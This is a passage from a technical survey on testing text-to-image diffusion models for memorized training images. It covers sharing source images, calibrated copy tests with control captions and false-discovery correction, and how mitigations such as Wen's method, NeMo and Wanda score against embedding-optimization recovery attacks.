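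The withdrawal has little effect on anyone who downloads only the source images of a known set, since there are at most a few hundred of these and people have looked at many of them. The danger is in bulk downloads, such as collecting thousands of control images or searching a large part of LAION for the nearest match. The links for these should come from the reissue, not an old copy of the list. Anyone who still has an image archive from before the withdrawal should not pass it on, because possessing abuse material is a crime in many countries and a research purpose is often no defence.

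### Sharing the source images

Copyright affects every known set, including those with no illegal content. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that LAION's dataset has a Creative Commons licence but that the images may be under copyright. The licence covers only the list LAION made, so it doesn't allow anyone to republish a photograph that belongs to a news agency or a carpet shop. For this reason, the researchers left the images out of their code and published only links.

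*Webster Memorized GT Images* hosts the pictures themselves. According to a note, they may be used only for research and evaluation, and the original copyright holders keep all their rights. The note is not a licence, because the uploader doesn't own the pictures. Some countries let researchers copy protected works for analysis, as the European Union does for text and data mining, but this permission does not generally extend to publishing the copies.

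Hosting the images makes tests much easier to repeat, and links alone have not kept the known sets intact. But hosting also takes some control away from the people in the pictures. If someone has a photograph removed from a website, the link to it stops working, as it should. A hosted copy stays online until somebody notices it and asks for its removal. This matters more for a portrait than for a picture of a rug, so a public archive should at least leave out private people and offer a way to request removal.

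As a compromise, *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi) shares links to the source images, all the measurements, and the generated pictures at only 32 pixels. Shrinking them makes sense, because a good copy of a protected photograph raises the same problem as the photograph itself. Pictures this small are of little use for recomputing SSCD scores, but the researchers also publish their scripts and use fixed seeds, so others can regenerate the full-size versions.

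Testers could also publish the SSCD descriptor of each source image alongside its link. The descriptor's 512 numbers are enough to score new outputs, even after the link has died, and they reveal far less than the picture does. Testers would still need to keep the images in a private archive for anyone who needs to verify a match, because measuring pixel distances and judging copies by eye require the images themselves.

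The prompts can also do harm, because people can use them to extract someone's picture. Hong and colleagues warn that their search method could hurt copyright holders and model owners. Majhi and Bagchi acknowledge the same risk for their test, which identifies the images a model reproduces. They consider the risk acceptable because the test requires the training images, so it mainly shows an owner what an outsider could already extract.

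That argument is weaker for a newly discovered portrait of a private person, since publishing the prompt would let anyone produce the picture. The tester can instead report the finding to the model's developer and count it in the published totals without releasing the prompt.

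## Running the test and putting an error rate on the result

A known set supplies the prompts and sometimes the source images. The tester still has to decide how many images to generate, what to compare them with, and how to turn the scores into a result. Published tests differ on all three, so two copying rates for the same model often measure different things. Most rates also lack an estimate of how many flagged images are false alarms.

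### Settings to fix before generating

A test that other people can repeat needs seven decisions, all written down in advance:

1. Name the exact weights and the output resolution. "Stable Diffusion 2" may mean version 2.0 or 2.1, and researchers have tested both.
2. Fix the sampler, the number of denoising steps and the guidance scale. The most common sampler, DDIM, normally adds no new noise after the start, so a seed always gives the same picture.
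3. Choose the number of seeds per prompt, and use the same seeds for every model in a comparison.
4. Decide whether to compare each picture with the prompt's own source image, with a template family, or with every source image in the set.
5. Record which SSCD network computes the scores and how large the pictures are when it receives them. *The Null Is the Hard Part* uses a larger network than usual, with 1,024 numbers per image instead of 512, so its scores may differ a little from those in other papers.
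6. Choose how to summarize the scores for each image, for example by the maximum or the median.
7. Put control captions through all the same steps.

Recent papers mostly use the same sampling settings (50 steps, a guidance scale of 7 or 7.5, and DDIM for Stable Diffusion 1.4), but they differ in how many images they generate per prompt and which images they compare them with. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, generate four images per prompt and compare each with all 500 source images in their set. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, generate ten per prompt and, in their controlled experiments, compare each only with the references for its own prompt.

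| Paper | Pictures per prompt | Compared with | SSCD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaziri and colleagues | 4 | All 500 source images | Mean, and share above a cut-off |
| *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* | 8 | Nearest training image | Mean |
| Hong and colleagues | 10 | The prompt's own source images | Best picture, mean of the best three, and share above 0.5 |
| Joo and colleagues | 10 (4 in one experiment) | The prompt's own references | Mean |
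| *How Diffusion Models Memorize* | 20 | The prompt's own source image | Whether any picture exceeds 0.7 |

The number of pictures generated matters most for training images that a model copies only occasionally. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi) found nine such images in MemBench. Their typical outputs looked little like the source, but for the median image, 7% of outputs scored above 0.5. If every seed has a 7% chance of producing the copy, the chance of seeing it at least once in n pictures is 1 − 0.93ⁿ. That is 25% with 4 pictures, 44% with 8, 52% with 10, 58% with 12 and 77% with 20. Reaching 95% takes 42 pictures.

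A test that counts a prompt as memorized when any output passes the cut-off will therefore count more prompts as memorized if more images are generated for each one. The mean score does not rise with the number of images, but occasional copies are easy to miss in it because 7% of the outputs barely change it.

The choice of source image can matter even more. For the 219 trigger prompts for Stable Diffusion 2, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* compares each output with the nearest training image and reports a similarity of 0.63. Majhi and Bagchi compare each output only with the image matched to its caption and get a median of 0.03. The two papers used different samplers and may have used different source files, but template copies almost certainly account for most of the gap.

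Comparing each output with the whole set catches these copies but also produces more chance matches. Suppose an unrelated picture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the cut-off against any one source image. Against 500 source images, its chance of passing at least once is about 5%, if the comparisons are independent. With 20 pictures per prompt, about 63% of prompts that produce no copies would still have at least one picture pass.

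Smaller details can also change the result. Hong and colleagues found that 45% of MemBench's pictures scored above 0.5. Majhi and Bagchi used the same model, sampler, steps and guidance scale, but 447 of their 1,811 pictures (25%) passed that threshold. They had only 61 of the 151 source images, and they stored the pictures at 128 pixels before scoring them. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

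### Comparing each image with controls

Neither the 45% nor the 25% has an error rate. A tester can count the pictures that score above 0.5 but cannot tell from that count how often an image the model has not memorized would do so too. That rate depends on the kind of picture, the number of outputs and the number of source images, so no single cut-off can have the same error rate in every test.

Majhi and Bagchi measure the error rate with control captions. They took 300 captions from the most-duplicated part of LAION-2B whose images the model had not memorized, and generated 12 pictures from each. For each of the 61 MemBench images, they generated one picture from every prompt that triggers it, a median of 21 pictures. An image's score is the median SSCD similarity between these pictures and the source image. Each control gets a score in the same way, from its own pictures and its own source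 image. The p-value of a MemBench image is then

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls. If two of 300 controls score at least as high as the image, p is 3/301, or about 0.01.

The formula's only assumption is exchangeability. If the model has not memorized an image, and the image is otherwise comparable to the controls, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. Such an image will therefore get a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of SSCD scores, so the tester doesn't need to model it.

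The assumption can fail if the controls are a different kind of picture from the candidates, or if the tester treats the two groups differently. A few memorized controls matter less. Their high scores can only raise the p-values of other images, so the test misses some copies but does not produce extra false alarms.

### Testing many images at once

If a tester accepted every image with a p-value of at most 0.05, a list of 61 unmemorized images would yield about three false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the images that the test flags. For m images and a chosen rate q, it works as follows:

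1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with kq/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is no greater than kq/m, and accept the k images with the smallest p-values.

Majhi and Bagchi call the accepted images certified. For 61 images and a rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05k/61, or about 0.00082k.

The number of controls matters because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(N + 1). With 61 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/62, or 0.016. The limit first reaches that value at k = 20, so the procedure certifies either at least 20 images or none. A perfect copy of one image would not be certified unless at least 19 other images also stood out. With 300 controls, the minimum falls to 1/301, or 0.0033, and the procedure can certify as few as five images.

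By the same arithmetic, a tester who wants to be able to certify as few as k of m images needs at least m/(kq) − 1 controls. At q = 0.05, certifying a single image out of 61 would take 1,219 controls. A tester who runs 500 images against 300 controls can certify either at least 34 images or none.

With 61 controls, the procedure certified 32 of the 61 MemBench images, and each of those 32 had scored higher than every control. With 300 controls, it certified the same 32 and four more. The controls in effect set the cut-off at a median similarity of 0.179, which an image had to exceed and which is far below the usual 0.5. The lowest score among the certified images was 0.202, and the highest among the rejected ones was 0.152.

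At a false-discovery rate of 5%, about two of the 36 certified images could be false alarms on average, and the test does not identify which ones. Someone who cares about one photograph, chosen before the test, can use that photograph's p-value without the false-discovery correction.

A variant by the statistician John Storey is less strict. If the model had memorized none of the 61 images, about half of their p-values would be above 0.5. Far fewer were, so the procedure estimates that about 29% of the images are not memorized and relaxes the limits. It certified 44 images at the same 5% rate.

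Majhi and Bagchi also repeated the test on random subsets of their outputs to see how many pictures it needs. With 300 controls, the test certified about 31 images on average from one picture per image and about 37 from two, and more pictures did not increase that number. With 12 pictures per image, 100 controls did almost as well as 300. Two pictures were enough here because many of the 36 images appear in most outputs. A list with more images that are copied only occasionally would need more pictures.

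### Two comparisons that give wrong error rates

Comparing each MemBench image with controls that also have their own captions keeps prompt-following from giving it an advantage, because both groups benefit from it. Majhi and Bagchi tried another way to get a p-value, which ranks the source image among many random images by similarity to the output. On 2,365 controls, where it should have found almost nothing, it produced 596 discoveries with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%. Captions describe their own images, so the test had mostly detected that the model follows prompts.

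Another shortcut is to generate one picture from each of many control captions, pool the scores, and draw 21 of them at random whenever the test needs a control median. This saves computation, but it makes the controls look too much alike. Some captions describe their images closely, so all their outputs score a little high, while the outputs of vaguer captions all score low. A real control's median therefore stays high or low however many pictures its caption produces. A random draw from the pool mixes scores from both kinds of caption, so its median almost always lands near the middle.

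The standard deviation of these artificial medians was 0.016, compared with 0.050 for real controls, so the range of normal scores was about three times too narrow. An image with a median similarity of 0.12 would seem about four standard deviations above a typical control, when it is really little more than one. The shortcut raised the number of certified images from 36 to 47. Adding captions would improve the controls, since extra pictures from the same captions don't show how much scores vary between captions.

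To check the correct version, the researchers treated 61 controls as candidates and tested them against the other 239. They repeated this with 20,000 random splits, and the procedure certified anything in only 0.01% of them. This supports the calculation but is weak evidence for the assumption that controls and MemBench images are comparable. Nobody can guarantee that assumption, whereas randomly split controls are comparable by construction. The check is also hard to fail, because at least six of the 61 have to outscore all 239 remaining controls before the procedure certifies any.

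### Typical and occasional copies

The median similarity score across seeds measures what the model typically generates. If the model copies a training image on 7% of seeds, the median output is not a copy, and the test will usually miss that image. The maximum score can detect such images, but it tends to rise with the number of outputs even when none is a copy. If 1% of control outputs score above 0.2, the highest of four scores will exceed 0.2 about 4% of the time, and the highest of 20 about 18% of the time. A fair test therefore needs the same number of outputs for every training image and every control.

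Majhi and Bagchi ran this version with 12 pictures each. On average, the calibrated maximum certified 46 of the 61 images, while the median certified 35 from the same number of pictures. They also applied MemBench's usual cut-off, which flags an image if any of its outputs scores above 0.5. This flagged 39 images, close to the 36 from the median test, but not the same ones:

| Result of the two tests | Images | Also certified by the calibrated maximum |
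|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 30 | About 30 |
| Flagged by the 0.5 cut-off only | 9 | About 7 |
| Certified by the median test only | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 16 | About 3 |

Most of the nine images that only the cut-off flagged are therefore probably real copies that appear occasionally. The six that only the median test certified are copied more consistently but less closely. None of their pictures scored above 0.5, but the typical picture was clearly closer to its source than the controls were to theirs.

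The 0.5 cut-off does better in this comparison than the paper's criticism of it might suggest. Only one of 2,365 control pictures passed it, and at that rate 1,826 pictures from unmemorized images would produce fewer than one false alarm. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single event, but even the upper end of the rate's 95% confidence interval would imply only about four. The controls were needed to show that the false-alarm rate was low. The cut-off's main weaknesses on this list are that it misses faint copies and gives an image with 138 prompts many more chances to pass than an image with one.

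The calibrated maximum is the better choice for testing whether a model *can* reproduce an image, since even one good copy of a private photograph is a leak. The median is better for judging what an ordinary user of the prompt will get. The tester has to choose between them before looking at the scores, because running both tests and reporting every image that either one certifies would push the false-discovery rate above the stated 5%.

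Limiting both groups to 12 pictures per image hardly changed the median test's result, but the groups still differ in their prompts. The pictures for a MemBench image come from many prompts, most of them written by a search algorithm, while all 12 pictures for a control come from a single web caption. With a list such as Webster's, which has one caption per entry, a tester can avoid this problem by using one caption per image and several seeds in both groups.

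### Template families as the unit of the test

Majhi and Bagchi compared each of the 164 source images with Stable Diffusion 2's outputs for that image's prompts, and the test certified none of the images. The median similarity was 0.030, lower than the controls' 0.058. A test of individual images misses template copies, which made up most of this model's output.

They then scored each output by its highest similarity to *any* of the 164 images, and did the same for the controls. The median rose to 0.72 for the trigger prompts and was 0.09 for the controls, none of which scored above 0.16. The test selected 189 of the 197 prompts.

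That result shows that nearly all the prompts produce copies, but not how many different layouts the model has memorized. For this, the researchers tested the set's 56 template families. They calculated each family's score in three steps:

1. Take all outputs from prompts whose matched source image belongs to the family.
2. For each output, find the highest similarity to any image in the family.
3. Take the median of these values.

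The researchers scored each control caption in the same way against the images of that family, so a large family's extra chances of a match affect the control scores too. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selected 27 of the 56 families, including six of the nine with three or more images.

The same outputs can therefore give a rate of 0% of images, 96% of prompts or 48% of families. The family rate is the most informative for a model that copies templates, because the prompt rate counts the same room again for every flooring product photographed in it, and the image rate doesn't count the room at all.

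The error rate is less reliable for families than for MemBench's images. Most of the source images show floors, but the control captions cover all kinds of subjects, so an ordinary flooring caption might produce a room that resembles the set more than any control does, without copying it. This probably does not explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.72 and 0.16, but it could affect weaker families. All the families also share one set of control outputs, while each has its own score. The proof behind the procedure does not cover this case, so the researchers call their use of it here heuristic. The comparison would be fairer with control captions that describe floors and rugs but whose images the model does not copy.

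### Testing a whole model at once

Sometimes the question is whether a model copies its training data at all, rather than which images it copies. For this, Majhi and Bagchi propose a swap test, which needs a set of training images and an equally large set of held-out images that the model never saw:

1. Generate pictures, and calculate how much closer they are to the training images than to the held-out images.
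2. Mix the two sets of real images, and relabel half of them at random as "training" and the rest as "held-out".
3. Repeat the calculation with the new labels.
4. After B relabellings, calculate p = (1 + number of relabellings that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A model that has not memorized its training images may well produce pictures of the same kind, but its outputs should not be systematically closer to those images than to others from the same source. If the developer chose the held-out images at random, the "training" and "held-out" labels are interchangeable for such a model, and the p-value is valid for any measure of closeness. The researchers used 199 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.005.

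Depending on the measure, a positive result can mean overfitting rather than copying. The researchers tested 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10, of which four clearly copied, 24 produced essentially no copies and one was borderline. One measure was the share of outputs whose nearest real image is a training image. It detected all four copying models but also gave a positive result for seven of the 24 that produced essentially no copies. The outputs of those seven leaned slightly towards the training images, which is overfitting, but did not reproduce them.

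Counting only very close matches solved this. The researchers set the distance limit at a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. They then counted the outputs within that distance of a training image and subtracted the number within that distance of a held-out image. This measure flagged all four copying models and none of the other 24. It was also more sensitive. When the researchers planted ten copies among 500 outputs of a model that copied nothing, it detected them in all five trials, while the nearest-image share needed about 50 copies.

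Most testers can use the simple count, although Majhi and Bagchi recommend a more elaborate measure from topology. Their measure combines the results for every distance below the limit and estimates how many different images the model copied. It depends a little less on the exact limit, but the simple count separated copying from non-copying models at least as well. The estimate also failed on Stable Diffusion, where it was about 30 higher than for the held-out images, although only five images had pixel-level copies.

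An older test for data copying shows why the relabelling is necessary. It checks whether generated images are closer to the training images than held-out images are, and counts that as copying. But a model that produces only very typical images will be close to all real images. One simulation drew training data from a bell curve in ten dimensions and used a "model" that sampled from a narrower curve without ever seeing that data. The older test wrongly detected copying, with a result 9.8 standard deviations from the expected value. The swap test found no evidence of copying (p = 0.91), because the samples were as close to the held-out points as to the training points.

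Outsiders have no random held-out set for Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi used training images that the model had not memorized as controls, comparing 61 at a time with the 61 MemBench images. On the measures they rely on, outputs from the trigger prompts gave a positive result with all five sets of controls, and outputs from control captions did not. But the older test's measure gave a positive result for the control captions even after relabelling. This suggests that the two sets of images are not fully interchangeable, so the p-values for Stable Diffusion are approximate. A developer who keeps a random sample of images out of training would not have this problem.

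### Limits of the guarantee

The 5% rate for individual images is an average over all the sets of controls a tester might draw. A particular set of 300 may give a somewhat higher or lower rate. Majhi and Bagchi note that stricter p-values can account for this variation, but a tester using them would certify fewer images. Changing the model or the sampling requires new control outputs, so the researchers regenerated the controls for each mitigation they re-scored.

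The guarantee limits false alarms, but not how many copies the test misses. The test also needs the source images and can check only for those on the list.

The evidence for the method on individual images comes from one benchmark of 61 images and three related models. With separate controls for each model, the median test certified 36 images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 35 for version 1.5 and 30 for Realistic Vision 5.1. Of the images certified for version 1.4, 32 were also certified for version 1.5 and 29 for Realistic Vision. Version 1.5 continues the training of 1.4, and Realistic Vision is a modified version of 1.5, so the later models may have inherited the copies with the weights. Agreement among these models therefore does not provide the independent confirmation that a separately trained model would.

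## Using the lists to score methods that suppress copying

Researchers use known sets mostly to score mitigations, which are changes to the prompt, the sampling or the model meant to stop the model from reproducing memorized images. They run the same trigger prompts with and without the change and compare how much the model copies. The scores depend heavily on which prompts researchers count and what they accept as a copy, and recent papers disagree about both.

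### How the methods work

Most mitigations intervene while the model generates a picture, without changing its weights. The simplest inserts random words or numbers into the prompt. A trigger prompt often depends on its wording, so a few stray words can stop it from producing the memorized image. The added words also give the model something irrelevant to draw.

Before generating an image, Wen and colleagues' method repeatedly adjusts the text embedding, which is the text encoder's output. It stops when their noise-difference score, which is high for trigger prompts, falls below a chosen target at the first denoising step. A lower target means a stronger intervention, and the method leaves prompts that already score below the target unchanged.

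A third method, by Jie Ren and colleagues, changes cross-attention, the part of the network through which words influence the picture. For each point in the picture, cross-attention gives the prompt's tokens weights that add up to 1. With trigger prompts, a few tokens, often including the marker that ends the prompt, get unusually large weights. Ren's method blocks this marker and the padding after it, and shifts attention to the marker that starts the prompt. The start marker is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the particular prompt.

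*You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that the end marker gets no extra attention in typical template copies, so blocking it can be counterproductive there. The paper's own method, GUARD, looks for the tokens with unusually high attention in each prompt and weakens those. It also changes the guidance formula:

ε̂ = ε₀ + s(ε⁺ − ε₀) − r(ε⁻ − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the noise prediction without a prompt, ε⁻ is the prediction with the prompt, and ε⁺ is the prediction with the prompt and with the attention weakened. s sets how strongly the sampler moves towards ε⁺, and r sets how strongly it moves away from ε⁻.

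Another method withholds or reverses guidance in the early steps, until the picture has left the region where guidance would pull it toward the memorized image. A related method adjusts the starting noise so that the picture leaves that region sooner.

The last group changes the model itself. NeMo, from Hintersdorf and colleagues, finds neurons that respond unusually strongly to a trigger prompt, checks how much each one contributes to the copying, and switches off the main contributors. Wanda, a pruning method that Ruchika Chavhan and colleagues adapted from language models, scores each weight by its size times the strength of the signal it receives, then sets the highest-scoring weights, typically the top 1%, to zero. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can turn off the other mitigations, but these changes stay in the model.

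### MemBench's scores

A method could stop copying by ruining the pictures, so Hong and colleagues also measure quality. MemBench generates ten pictures from each trigger prompt and records their SSCD similarity to the memorized images. It also averages two other scores over the ten pictures. The CLIP score is the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the picture, and the aesthetic score is the predicted rating that LAION used to filter its data. Hong and colleagues include the aesthetic score because some pictures made with copying suppressed were distorted or had lost most of their detail, yet still had a low SSCD and a high CLIP score.

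A mitigation also must not worsen the images generated from ordinary prompts, so MemBench generates one image from each caption in the COCO validation set and measures the same two quality scores.

Even a new picture will have some SSCD similarity to the memorized image if it shows the same subject. To find a realistic lower limit, Hong and colleagues entered the trigger prompts into Google's image search. The pictures it returned had an SSCD similarity of 0.088 to the memorized images and a CLIP score of 0.310. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches a CLIP score of 0.273 on these prompts without mitigation. A good mitigation should therefore bring SSCD down to about 0.088 and keep the CLIP score at 0.273 or above.

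None of the methods does both. The table shows some of the settings that Hong and colleagues tried on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The SSCD scores are for the best of the ten pictures.

| Method | SSCD | Pictures above 0.5 | CLIP score | Aesthetic score | CLIP score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.641 | 45.1% | 0.273 | 5.25 | 0.321 |
| Image search | 0.088 | – | 0.310 | – | – |
| 1 random word | 0.497 | 26.5% | 0.269 | 5.20 | 0.316 |
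| 6 random words | 0.228 | 5.6% | 0.258 | 5.10 | 0.299 |
| 6 random numbers | 0.228 | 5.5% | 0.258 | 5.06 | 0.298 |
| Ren, weakest | 0.289 | 8.3% | 0.263 | 5.17 | 0.316 |
| Ren, strongest | 0.275 | 5.0% | 0.254 | 5.14 | 0.304 |
| Wen, target 7 | 0.410 | 13.4% | 0.270 | 5.16 | 0.321 |
| Wen, target 3 | 0.181 | 1.5% | 0.264 | 5.11 | 0.321 |
| Wen, target 2 | 0.096 | 0.1% | 0.242 | 4.97 | 0.321 |

The strongest Wen setting almost matches the SSCD of the image search, but its CLIP score drops by 0.031. (The paper's text gives 0.025, which does not match its table.) Hong and colleagues suspect that pictures with such a drop are only marginally related to their prompts. With a target of 3, the CLIP score drops by only 0.009, so most of the loss comes from tightening the target further, which removes about one more copy in every 70 pictures.

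Some of the drop in CLIP score may not be a real loss. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports an average CLIP score of 0.346 without mitigation for prompts that reliably produce verbatim copies, compared with 0.299 for a sample of prompts from the training data. The copied photograph fits the caption well because the two appeared together on the web. A new picture that followed the prompt as well as Stable Diffusion usually does would still score lower than the copy.

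Wen's method has the best trade-off in the table and is the only one that doesn't worsen results on COCO prompts. Both results may overstate how well it works. MemBench's search selected prompts by their noise difference, which is the quantity that Wen's method reduces. MemBench probably contains few prompts that cause copying without a large difference, and the method would leave many such prompts unchanged.

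The COCO scores are surprising at the strictest targets. *The Null Is the Hard Part* notes that the benchmark's code measures the difference over ten pictures together, so a target of 5 corresponds to about 1.6 per picture. By the same conversion, a target of 2 is about 0.63. The typical control caption starts at 0.9, so a target that low should alter many ordinary prompts, yet the COCO scores are identical to three decimal places. COCO captions may start lower than the controls did, or the benchmark may have applied the target to a single picture per COCO caption, which would make it about three times as lenient as on trigger prompts. Anyone who reuses these settings should check how many ordinary prompts the method changes.

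A service could instead apply a mitigation only to prompts that a detector flags. Joo and colleagues tried this with Wen's detector, at a setting that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. Average SSCD on 500 trigger prompts fell from 0.55 to 0.35, compared with 0.21 when they applied the mitigation to every prompt. Ordinary images were hardly worse on average, but the detector missed some prompts that cause copying, which forfeited more than a third of the possible reduction.

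### Leaving out the weak prompts

The average over a known set includes prompts that never produced much copying. *You Don't Need All That Attention*, from March 2026, argues that this makes mitigations look better than they are. The researchers started from Webster's 500 prompts and kept only those with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 before mitigation. This left 72 verbatim and 143 template prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 96 template prompts for version 2. They also report results for all 500, so the effect of the filter is visible:

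| Method | All 500, version 1.4 | Verbatim, version 1.4 | Template, version 1.4 | Template, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.524 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random words | 0.366 | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Wen | 0.255 | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Ren | 0.350 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Starting noise | 0.239 | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD | 0.201 | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

It is worth scoring verbatim and template copies separately, because an overall average can hide a method's weakness on one kind. Wen's method seems to work well across all 500 prompts, with an average of 0.255. It nearly eliminates verbatim copies, but the strongest template copies still score 0.545, above the usual cut-off. No method gets these template prompts much below 0.5 in version 1.4.

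The 0.7 filter compares each picture with the training image that belongs to the prompt, so it drops prompts that reproduce another member of the same template family. It also drops most prompts that cause copying only on some seeds, although these may be the hardest for a mitigation to catch. If a prompt passed the filter partly because of lucky seeds, new pictures from it will tend to score lower even if the mitigation does nothing. To avoid attributing this drop to the mitigation, a tester can select prompts with one set of seeds and measure the unmitigated model again with another.

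A method's setting matters as much as the choice of prompts, so an SSCD figure means little without the CLIP score at the same setting. Each figure in the table is the lowest SSCD a method reached while keeping its CLIP score within 15% of a reference value. The researchers also report results at the settings with the best CLIP score. At those settings, on the template prompts for version 2, GUARD's SSCD is 0.558 instead of 0.193, and Wen's is 0.630 instead of 0.260.

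### The same mitigations with an error rate

Majhi and Bagchi rescored MemBench's mitigations with their calibrated median test, using the same 61 images and new control pictures for each mitigation. For comparison, they also applied the 0.5 rule, which is met if a single picture scores above the cut-off.

| Mitigation | Images certified | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule | Pictures above 0.5, of 1,811 | Pixel-level copies |
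|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 | 39 |
| 4 random words | 11 | 22 | 171 | 3 |
| 4 random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 | 3 |
| Ren | 6 | 17 | 114 | 1 |
| Wen, benchmark's target | 0 | 21 | 73 | 0 |
| Wen, stronger target | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0 |

Most of the mitigations roughly halve the number of copied images under the 0.5 rule, but remove between two-thirds and all of them under the calibrated test. The difference is clearest for the benchmark's Wen target, where the 0.5 rule flags 21 images and the calibrated test certifies none.

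Both results can be true because the median test measures typical copying, while the rule also catches occasional copies. Under Wen's method, the model no longer typically copies these images but still does occasionally. The 73 pictures above 0.5 are unlikely to be chance matches, since control pictures from the unmitigated model almost never scored that high. The 21 is the more relevant number for someone whose private photograph is on the list.

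Certifying zero images also does not rule out typical copying. The procedure here certifies either at least five images or none, so up to four could still stand out from every control. Majhi and Bagchi recommend a calibrated maximum for counting occasional copies, but they scored the mitigations with the median. There is therefore no error rate yet for the number of occasional copies that survive the mitigations.

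A lost certification does not by itself prove that copying decreased, because the image may have been only just above the limit. The researchers therefore compared each image with itself, with and without each mitigation. The mitigations clearly reduce copying. The median similarity of all 36 images fell under every mitigation, typically by 0.26 to 0.43, while the controls changed by less than 0.01.

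It is harder to predict which images will survive. The same nine images remained certified with both random words and random numbers. Before mitigation, the survivors had been about as close to their sources as the other images (median similarity of 0.458 against 0.451), so a tester can't assume that a mitigation suppresses the weaker copies first.

In testing Wen's method, Majhi and Bagchi departed from MemBench's procedure by adjusting the embedding for one picture at a time. MemBench adjusts it for ten together, which can leave some pictures above the target if others are well below it.

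### Partial copies and hidden copies

A mitigation may also remove most of a copy but leave part of it. Di and colleagues tested three mitigations that change the model's weights: NeMo, Wanda and a version of Stable Diffusion that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned. They used FB-Mem, their method for comparing foregrounds and backgrounds separately. Most of the mitigations removed over 90% of verbatim copies, and copied backgrounds largely disappeared, but copied foregrounds persisted. This matters because the foreground is more likely to contain a person or a protected design. FB-Mem produces false matches on small objects, so the number of persistent foreground copies may be somewhat too high.

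Di and colleagues also found that one prompt could still lead to copies of several training images after mitigation. NeMo selects neurons for one prompt at a time, so they grouped similar prompts and switched off all the neurons found for any prompt in the group. They scored each picture by how its copying changed, giving, for example, 2 points when a verbatim copy disappeared and 0.5 when it became a foreground copy. Their grouped version averaged 0.83 points, compared with 0.79 for Wanda and 0.74 for NeMo. The order partly depends on the chosen point values, and the lead over Wanda is small. Image quality also fell, from 4.02 for the unmitigated model to 3.63 for NeMo and 3.52 for the grouped version on Q-Align, an automatic quality rating.

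*Finding DoRI*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, raises a more basic objection to pruning. Its researchers, who include all the developers of NeMo, tested whether the memorized images were still in the model after NeMo and Wanda had stopped the original prompts from producing them. Their attack works as follows:

1. Start from the text embedding of the original trigger prompt.
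2. Add noise to the memorized image, and measure how well the pruned model predicts that noise with this embedding.
3. Change the embedding slightly to improve the prediction.
4. Repeat 50 times with new noise and a new time-step, then generate ten pictures from the result.

An image counts as still memorized if any of the ten scores above 0.7 on SSCD. These are the shares for verbatim copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and for the clearly memorized images the researchers selected for version 2:

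| Mitigation | Original prompt, version 1.4 | After the attack, version 1.4 | Original prompt, version 2 | After the attack, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 20% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% | 0% | 53% |

The attack uses the image it is trying to recover, so it might be writing that image into the embedding instead of finding it in the model. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the compressed picture has only 16,384. The researchers tested this possibility on images the model had not memorized. After 50 steps, the attack had reproduced hardly any of them, and reproducing an arbitrary image reliably took more than 500 steps. In the model pruned with NeMo, a single step recovered 73% of the memorized images, which is good evidence that the pruned model still contains them. It does not show that an outsider could extract an unknown image,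 because the attack requires having the image to begin with.

The researchers then asked whether pruning fails because memorization has no single location. They attacked one memorized image from 100 random starting embeddings, and all 100 attempts reproduced it. The resulting embeddings were widely scattered, and the activations they caused differed about as much as those for prompts that produce different images. In most layers, the weights that Wanda selected for pruning overlapped by less than 60% between two of these embeddings. Pruning 10% of the weights instead of 1% removed the images but badly damaged the model.

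The title of a November 2026 paper, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, seems to contradict this. The paper measures how much the prompt changes the attention pattern of each head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. Weakening the three most-changed heads in each early layer reduced copying substantially, while weakening the three least-changed heads had almost no effect. But the experiment used the original trigger prompts. Most likely, a few heads carry the signal from a caption to the memorized image, while the image itself is stored more widely and can be reached by other routes. Blocking the usual route could therefore help a service that accepts only text, but a developer who releases the weights needs to remove the image itself.

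*Finding DoRI* tries to do this by fine-tuning the whole model. The researchers repeatedly use the attack to find embeddings that bring back a memorized image, then train the model to produce a similar but different picture from them. Ordinary LAION images in the training data preserve the model's general ability. After five passes through the data, the attack recovered only 2% of the images from version 1.4 and 6% from version 2. SISS, an earlier method for removing single images, left 39% recoverable in version 1.4. These results are promising, but the researchers trained and tested the model with the same attack, so a different one might recover more.

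### Tuning to the same prompts

Researchers have scored mitigations on the same prompts for years. Joo and colleagues (October 2026) and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) both use 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2. Using the same prompts makes results easier to compare, but the prompts cover few distinct images, especially for version 2.

The old prompts are also of little use on newer models. *You Don't Need All That Attention* ran the 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, and only 39 scored above 0.3. The paper's method reduced the average score for those 39 from 0.337 to 0.168. Most of these images were probably not copies in the first place, so the reduction is weak evidence that the method would stop copying in that model.

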